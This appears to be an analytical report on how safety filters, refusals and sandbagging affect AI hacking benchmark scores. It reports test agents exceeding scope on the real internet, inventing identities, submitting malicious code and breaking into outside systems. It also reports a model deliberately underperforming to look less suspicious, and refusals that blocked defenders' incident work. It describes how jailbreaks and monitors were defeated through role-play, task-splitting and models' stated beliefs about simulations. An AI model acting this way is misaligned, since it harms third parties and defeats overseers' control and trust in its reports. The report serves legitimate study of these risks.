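There is little direct evidence on that, and it is mostly negative. The UK institute's *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports no overt signs of sandbagging in its then-recent tests of frontier models. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that monitoring of its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging either. The card also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks unnoticed. The absence of visible signs is less reassuring for a model with those skills. Even a small Llama model had surprised the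 UK researchers with how subtly it could sandbag when told to.

The clearest unprompted case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. According to *Overview*, a third party's summary of the system card, the model used leaked answers to build suspiciously accurate predictors, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious." Anthropic's card describes a similar episode with an earlier version of the model. A search accidentally returned an answer the model had been told not to look up. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the source, and deliberately widened the margin of error around it.

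In both cases, the model deliberately underperformed on a task to cover up an unfair advantage. Hiding a dangerous skill from a safety test would be a more serious problem for a hacking score, and neither case shows that. But both show that a model can weaken its work to influence how an observer sees it, without being told to.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied a related risk, that a model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding success. Developers sometimes use this method, which rewards a model's successful attempts, to bring out dangerous abilities before release. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. The researchers trained models to resist in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related tasks. Current frontier models did not resist on their own, but some reasoned explicitly about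 holding back when given enough information about their training, and more often when they came across that information while working than when the prompt stated it. Monitors detected the specially trained models, and fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly restored their abilities.

### Hidden ability or no ability

Repeated failure cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, although a single genuine success proves that it has it. Jang and colleagues propose two signs that a failing model has the ability: it succeeds on a closely similar prompt, or a slightly modified copy of it succeeds on the same prompt. The passwords in the UK game provide the first kind of evidence, and training on one worked example provides the second.

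By the second standard, the stock Gemma 31B may have had hidden ability on the security tasks, because an altered copy succeeded in 21 of 150 runs on tasks that the stock model almost always failed. But the same was true of ordinary coding, where nobody would expect a model to hide its ability. To show sandbagging, a study must therefore also show that the failures depend on the test itself.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a design that comes close to meeting this requirement. Each question appears once on its own and once with a note presenting it as part of a dangerous-capability test. The researchers use the plain version as a baseline and test whether the model does worse with the note. An evaluator could do the same with hacking tasks, running each version several times to allow for chance. A drop in success with the note would show that the model's performance depends on what it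 is told about the test. The evaluator would still have to check for ordinary refusals, since a note about danger could trigger them in a cautious model.

If the score is equally low in both forms, the model may lack the ability, or it may recognise both as tests. A real lack of ability is more likely if the model also fails after training on worked examples of the same kind of task in the same format, and if its mistakes stay consistent when the task is reworded. Soopal and colleagues add that anyone validating a detector on a model known to sandbag must confirm that the model does so under the exact prompt in use. Eight of their trained models underperformed with one prompt and behaved almost normally with another, so failing to flag them under the second prompt would not be a detector error.

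An outside tester of a closed model can reword tasks and change the description of the test with ordinary access, but needs the developer's cooperation to fine-tune the model on worked hacking examples.

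## One model tested with and without its safeguards

A developer can isolate the effect of safeguards better than an outsider with an altered copy, because it can switch off its own filters without changing the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. However, Anthropic published hacking scores for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, the public version, so readers have to estimate Fable 5's performance from a third model, Claude Opus 4.8.

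### What happens to a flagged run

Anthropic trained Fable 5's two-stage filter on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate the jailbreaks Anthropic worries about most (attempts to get around safeguards), and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible. The filter is designed to block work that could serve either attackers or defenders, so an honest penetration tester will trigger it too.

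Anthropic treats Fable 5's hacking performance as almost identical to Opus 4.8's, because the filter fired on all of Fable 5's hacking tests and Opus 4.8 then took over. This is probably close, but Fable 5's actual performance could be higher or lower.

Fable 5 might do better than Opus 4.8 because the safeguards don't trigger immediately. On ExploitBench, they flagged nearly every run, but only after 27 turns on average, and a run could last 300 turns. The stronger model worked on the task until the run was flagged, so Opus 4.8 may have taken over from a better position than it would have reached alone.

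Opus 4.8's scores might also overstate the hacking ability available to the public, because Anthropic tested the model with safeguards off. For security work that Fable 5 blocks, Anthropic recommends using Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which vets users. This implies that Opus 4.8 also blocks some requests from unvetted users.

The filter also fires at different points in different tests. Kassianik and colleagues found that the public version of Fable 5 stopped before its first command in every Cybench run. It therefore scored zero on a test that Anthropic no longer runs because strong models solve nearly all of it.

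### Why the gap ranges from 6 points to 80

The difference in score between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly measures what the fallback withholds from the public, and it varies greatly between tests. The table also includes two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran all the tests itself, with safeguards off.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
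| CyberGym: reproduced a described flaw | 78.1% | – | 83.8% | – |
| OSS-Fuzz: caused a memory crash or better | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 17 targets |
| CyScenarioBench: completed the attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | – |
| ExploitBench: average flags, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
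| Firefox 147: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must produce an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz provides about 830 starting points in fully patched software, with no hint of where a flaw might be. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built, requires a series of dependent attack steps across a simulated network. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for progress on each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found, and the agent has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret file. This test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so success isn't a complete attack on a user's browser.

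Opus 4.8 is only 5.7 points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but 79.6 points behind on Firefox. The Firefox test gives half credit for controlling a register, one of the processor's small internal stores, which is a common step towards a full exploit. Counting the runs that reached this stage shows where Opus 4.8 falls behind:

| Model | Got at least register control, of 250 | Got a working exploit | Share converted |
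|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 4.8 usually gets partway to a working exploit but doesn't finish, whereas Mythos 5 nearly always finishes once it gets that far. The gap between them is therefore small on a test where a crash earns credit and large on one where only a finished exploit counts. The size of the gap also depends on the measure within ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 captured about twice as many flags as Opus 4.8 but produced 66 times as many full exploits.

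CyberGym also leaves little room for higher scores. Opus 4.8 produced some kind of crash in 95.7% of its tasks and Mythos 5 in 99.4%. Anthropic had dropped the test by the time it released Opus 5 because scores were so high.

Fallback to Opus 4.8 withholds only the difference in skill between the two models. An attacker loses little when reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, if Opus 4.8 does not refuse, but loses a great deal when trying to build a working browser exploit.

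Late refusals might explain part of Opus 4.8's low conversion rate. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to limited skill, which is the more likely explanation given how difficult the final stage is, but it publishes no refusal counts alongside these scores. Counting the refusals among the 150 runs that got partway and stopped there would test that explanation.

### How much refusal can remain with the filters off

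Mythos 5 still has its trained refusals. Anthropic sent Mythos 5 and Fable 5 harmful requests on 16 subjects without the production filters. Mythos 5 gave harmless answers 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%. The rates are similar, as one would expect from two models with identical weights. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

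A high score limits how much these refusals could have lowered it. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 Firefox runs, so refusals could have caused at most five failures. For Mythos 5, the maximum is 29. Hidden refusals could explain more failures on ExploitBench, where even Mythos 5.1 fell short of a full exploit in 188 of 410 runs.

In half of the ExploitBench runs, agents that gave up early got the message telling them to keep trying. With the message, the average number of flags rose from 10.44 to 10.75 for Mythos 5, from 9.62 to 10.14 for Opus 5 and from 11.80 to 12.61 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 therefore lost only about 3% of its flags by giving up early, and some of that difference could be chance, because the averages come from separate runs. But these results are weak evidence about refusals, since a model that objects to a task may object again when told to continue.

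The name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't fully identify a version either. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. Both descriptions can be true if testers turn off all the safeguards while customers keep some. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both kinds. An outside result for "Mythos 5.1" could therefore come from a model with or without trained refusals.

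Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. If a hacking test's prompt contains such a claim, the claim may reduce refusals more for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5. Part of the gap between their scores would then reflect willingness rather than ability.

### Later releases let everyone look for bugs

Anthropic released Opus 5 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and gave it Fable 5's cyber filter, except that anyone can use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but attackers can read open-source code too. thezvi also points out in *Claude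 Opus 5* that the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, has the same exception. The exception matters because Anthropic's general and restricted models are nearly equal at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all caused crashes on 79% or 80% of targets. They differed in what they could do after causing a crash, and the filter still blocks those later steps.

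Anthropic still says that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, again because the filter fired on every hacking test. This reasoning holds for those four tests, which all ask for exploits, but not for ordinary searches for bugs in source code, which the filter should now let Fable 5.1 do itself. A public user may therefore get bug-finding close to Mythos's level, but exploit-writing no better than Opus 4.8's.

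One of the published comparisons with Opus 4.8 is probably wrong. In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but the later system card for Opus 5 gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the later one looks like the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 scored zero. If so, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 points, not 41.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce false alarms. It took a sample of real security-related requests to older Opus models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how often each filter would have blocked them. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose to block more than Opus 5 does because Fable 5.1 is the stronger model. Differences between the two public versions on security work may therefore come from their filters as well as the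 models themselves.

Anthropic loosened the filter again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Both could be true if most of the old blocks were false alarms. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and hands such requests to Opus 4.8. A benchmark made up of exploit tasks might therefore show no change, even though an ordinary programmer would notice far fewer blocks.

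The latest results also show a modest gap in bug-finding on Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which covers 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Some of these vulnerabilities could have appeared in the models' training data, which would raise both scores.

Under the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lifts blocks on Opus 5 for vetted users doing work such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Enterprise customers can also apply to have penetration testing unblocked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, through the same program. Enterprise customers outside the program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws,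 but they don't get direct access to the model.

### Government tests of the model and of its filter

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and the filter separately. It used early checkpoints of Mythos 5, copies saved before training was complete, to measure the model's abilities. It then tried to get past the final version of Fable 5's filter. Anthropic counts the Mythos 5 results as obtained with safeguards off.

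The institute tests ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. Mythos 5 completed a corporate network called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 on "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that only Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, has completed.

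An early checkpoint of Opus 5 did about as well. Anthropic quotes the institute's finding that the checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts and reached step 22 of "Doing Life". With only ten attempts per model, the difference between six and eight completions could easily be chance. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside.

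This contrasts with the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Opus 5 only 52.4%. The likely reason is that the institute builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent has to connect many known weaknesses but rarely needs to write a difficult new exploit. Restricting only exploit-writing skill would therefore do less to limit this kind of attack.

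The ranges are easier for the agent than real networks because nobody is defending them and their systems record suspicious activity without acting on it. But the institute's Opus 5 tests allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and it expects that a larger budget would improve the results. Testing without safeguards also carries risks. For example, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during the institute's July 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub.

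A test of safeguards has the opposite problem from a test of ability, because a failed attack might only mean that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed one, its safeguards were probably the cause.

The UK institute's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attack techniques within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. These results were interim, and the institute warns against using these times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models. Still, the results show that a score of zero on plain requests is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could obtain, at least for short tasks.

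Anthropic's contractors had less success with Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got an exploit by combining Fable 5.1's help on innocuous-looking parts with a weaker model's work on the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. That is plausible for flaws already well documented, and running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would easily test it.

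Fallback to an older model complicates these tests too. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's analysis of the Fable 5.1 release, points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Such a break counts against the public product, but it gives the attacker only the older model's ability.

### OpenAI's Critical rating and its public version

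OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. On September 3, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and released it to the public the same day.

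According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the public version at launch to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and blocked it from creating exploits. The same article gives Astra's scores as 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits. A version that blocks exploit creation could not have earned those scores, so they must come from one with at least that restriction lifted.

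It's harder to tell from the scores whether that version was helpful-only. This hardly matters for ExploitBench, because refusals can't have lowered a perfect score. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, so it failed more than half of the tasks. If its trained refusals were still active, some of those failures might be refusals, and the score would be a lower limit on its ability. If OpenAI had removed those refusals, the failures would reflect the difficulty of the tasks and the limits on time and tools. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the Critical rating, because refusals can't make a model seem more capable than it is.

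Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, none of which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified. The discoveries are strong evidence of Astra's ability, because nobody could have trained the model on the answers. The comparison with Sol is weaker evidence of progress unless both models ran with the same safeguards. Sol refused most of its Cybench runs before OpenAI verified the testers' account, so comparing Astra with Sol as it ran before verification would greatly exaggerate Astra's lead.

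After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and that Astra never did. It doesn't say whether Astra was also tested without safeguards. If Astra's safeguards were on, they may have blocked some of the behaviour the test was meant to detect, in which case part of the improvement would be due to the safeguards rather than the model.

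OpenAI gives vetted users more access through its Daybreak programme. At Astra's launch, according to Android Central, advanced uses such as exploit creation were planned for these users but not yet available. By GPT-6.2 Astra, the programme had the Blue and Red tiers described earlier, so a score from "a Daybreak account" is ambiguous unless the tester names the tier.

In November, OpenAI added a specialist model to the programme. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are exploitable, while staying within limits that researchers set. A gap between this model and the public Astra would therefore reflect both its extra security training and its fewer restrictions. Comparing Fable with Mythos avoids this problem because they have the same weights.

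The two companies' risk ratings aren't comparable either. Anthropic has two tiers, and the upper one requires a model to run complete operations on its own, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to meet only one of two conditions. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in its lower tier, where large operations still depend on people, but added the Fable safeguards because of the model's test scores. The labels alone therefore don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.

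### Why public leaderboards give different figures

Anthropic warns that its ExploitBench scores may not be comparable with those on public leaderboards, because it switched all safeguards off and leaderboards may test models as their developers deploy them. The warning may also apply to GPT-5.5's score in Anthropic's own table, an average of 4.44 flags, just below Opus 4.8's 5.56. Anthropic cannot turn off OpenAI's filters, and it generally takes other developers' figures from their publications or from leaderboards. If GPT-5.5 refused some of its runs, its ability could equal or exceed that of Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 seldom refused on Cybench, so the effect may be small, but ExploitBench requires much more exploit-writing.

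Even with safeguards off, the same ExploitBench runs can produce very different percentages depending on the measure. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags, which is 67% of the maximum. It scored 78% on a measure that combines three attempts at each flaw, and it produced a full exploit in 32% of runs. A headline figure such as Astra's 100% is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

Time limits also affect scores. For its Opus 5 results, Anthropic raised the limit on each ExploitBench run from the standard 5 hours to 12, so that an agent would run out of turns before it ran out of time. On ExploitGym, thezvi notes that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. ExploitGym also has a judge check that an exploit used the intended flaw. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge, so a leaderboard with one independent judge could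 accept different exploits.

Cyber filters can also lower scores on tests that have nothing to do with hacking. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, and paddo reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards. For two versions with the same weights, the loss works out as follows:

points lost = share of runs the filter affects × drop in success on those runs

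The drop in success on affected runs can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the filter must have affected at least 5.1% of all Terminal-Bench runs. If the fallback model did 25 points worse on the affected runs, the filter would have affected about a fifth of all runs. Without a fallback model, every affected run would fail, so the same share of affected runs would lower the overall success rate far more.

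The share also varies between developers. thezvi reports that on another benchmark, FrontierBench, the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers triggered fell from 42% to 5% with the release of Opus 5, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. In a ranking of public versions on that benchmark, filters would have lowered the earlier Anthropic model's score but not Sol's.

A model's leaderboard score can also change when the model has not. In July 2026, according to paddo, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Conversely, part of Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 on a public leaderboard could come from a looser filter that interrupts it less often.

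## Evidence from real attacks, test incidents and defenders' work

The experiments on authorization framing used practice systems as targets, so a false claim of permission could do no harm. In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers who were using the same kind of claim to break into real organizations.

### Attackers who posed as testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to exploiting it.

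Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to their success. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked routine in isolation. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging one prompt at a time leaves this gap. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, but only after it had launched its campaign.

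Erdem told four models that they were carrying out an approved assessment, which is roughly the story that real attackers have used. Authorized-test prompts are therefore more realistic than openly malicious ones for estimating what a practised attacker could get from a model, and a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is less reassuring than it looks.

The case doesn't show how much the story helped, because the attackers also split up the work and Anthropic gives no count of refused requests. The few successes among 30 targets don't measure the safeguards either. Some targets were presumably well defended, and Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

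Reports of this kind also cover only the attackers that a developer catches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### The UK institute's tests on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. The totals imply this breakdown:

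| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but these events were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on the code-sharing site GitHub.

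In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive people. The prompt didn't forbid it either, because until then it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the behavior, since agents in other runs went outside the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

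AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet apparently still thought the developers there were part of the exercise. If that reasoning reflects what the agent believed, an agent can continue to believe it is in an exercise after discovering that much of the setting is real.

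Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the five other models did nothing similar in 44 runs, so differences in skill or training must also have mattered.

### Four break-ins during simulated exercises

On July 30, two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the agent was working on a capture-the-flag task built by Irregular, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. The prompt also set no limits on where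 to look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security vendor's database | Simulated |
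| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, scanned nearby addresses and broke into an outside system | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to quit, then broke into an outside machine | Part of the exercise |

The models in the first three incidents lacked Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring. Unlike helpful-only versions, they still had their safety training, but it did not prevent the incidents.

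In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it faults the models for reading evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

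The strongest evidence of biased reading comes from Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of them.

The July account had also praised the research model for stopping once it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

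### Permission mattered more than realism for one model

Anthropic also edited the transcripts to see which cues would have made a difference. Researchers cut a run off shortly before a harmful step, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue many times. For Opus 4.7, they measured how often it went on to interact with the real company's system:

| Added to the transcript | Continued |
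|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% was reading pages or data, and only about 2% involved changing data, scanning or trying to get past a login. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference. It had assumed permission because the exercise network could reach the site and the names matched. When researchers asked whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

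These results agree with those of Jones and colleagues, whose agents usually recognized a realistic site as a production system when asked, but attacked it anyway. They also include a comparison, missing from the earlier experiment, in which only the evidence about permission changes.

Mythos 5 reacted differently. When it was about to publish the package, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without those signs. A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

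A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the continuation. This suggests that stating the scope once, at the start of a test run lasting hundreds of turns, may not be enough. However, the researchers inserted the reminder after the model had settled on its plan, and a limit stated at the start might keep it from forming such a plan.

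It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or was making excuses. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers presented their question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity showed some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats them as inconclusive. Hacking scores are hard to interpret for a related reason. An agent that attacks willingly when a task is presented as a simulation may believe it is one, or may not much care whether it is.

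### The cost of testing without filters

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that safeguards were deliberately omitted in both Anthropic's tests and AISI's. In these incidents, measuring ability without them led to harm or attempted harm to people who had no part in the test.

Leaving the filters on would have prevented the break-ins only by stopping the test. Anthropic ran the classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the first three transcripts, and all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. The description of a hacking exercise probably triggered them, before the agent had attacked anyone. When the researchers scored only the agent's actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from before the agent reached the internet.

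More selective checks missed many actions. Claude Code's automatic mode, which screens each action before it runs, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation. When the model's reasoning was removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

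Testers therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the model judging whether hacking is acceptable. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its ranges, and will require a reason for granting internet access. Anthropic has built monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Some precautions could also change scores. When researchers gave the research model a penalty-free way to end an impossible task, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. Quitting was the right response to that task, but on a very hard one the same option might end some runs that would have succeeded. Scores from before and after the option is added may therefore not be comparable.

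Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation as a simulated test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell they are being tested.

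### Refusals during a break-in

OpenAI says the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that other companies' safeguards were blocking its investigation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They wanted the agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The requests to models on providers' servers contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send any of the stolen credentials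 outside the company.

Fortune (2026), drawing on a later report by Hugging Face, identifies the first models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Neither account gives a more precise refusal rate, and the phrase doesn't distinguish between work the models themselves declined and work an external filter blocked.

The experience seems to conflict with the defensive test by Kassianik and colleagues, where Fable 5 seldom refused. The material may explain the difference. In the student contest, models refused malware analysis far more often than log analysis, and analysing an attacker's log full of working exploit code involves both. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign, so it can help with such work when its safeguards allow it.

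In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work while an attack may be under way. Attackers lose no time, because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Bianco adds that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that used to make the restrictions worth tolerating.

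Bianco is right that refusals hinder defenders, but doesn't measure how much, relying on the Hugging Face case and the student contest and giving no refusal counts from Cisco's own work. The claim that attackers face no such obstacles is also too strong. The 2025 group used Claude, had to invent a cover story and split up its work, and then lost its accounts. An attacker with a good open-weight model avoids all of that, so Bianco's argument gets stronger as those models improve.

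### Why developers don't just trust defenders

The espionage campaign is the best argument for the developers' caution. Its operators claimed to be defenders, so a filter that let users through because of that claim would have let them through too. Hugging Face accepts that some restrictions are needed, and writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

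Developers have responded by checking users' identities outside the conversation, through programs such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group that protects critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders while limiting misuse. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents the increase as better handling of inappropriate requests. The refusal rate doesn't show how many legitimate requests Astra refuses, and Forlini notes that it may refuse some.

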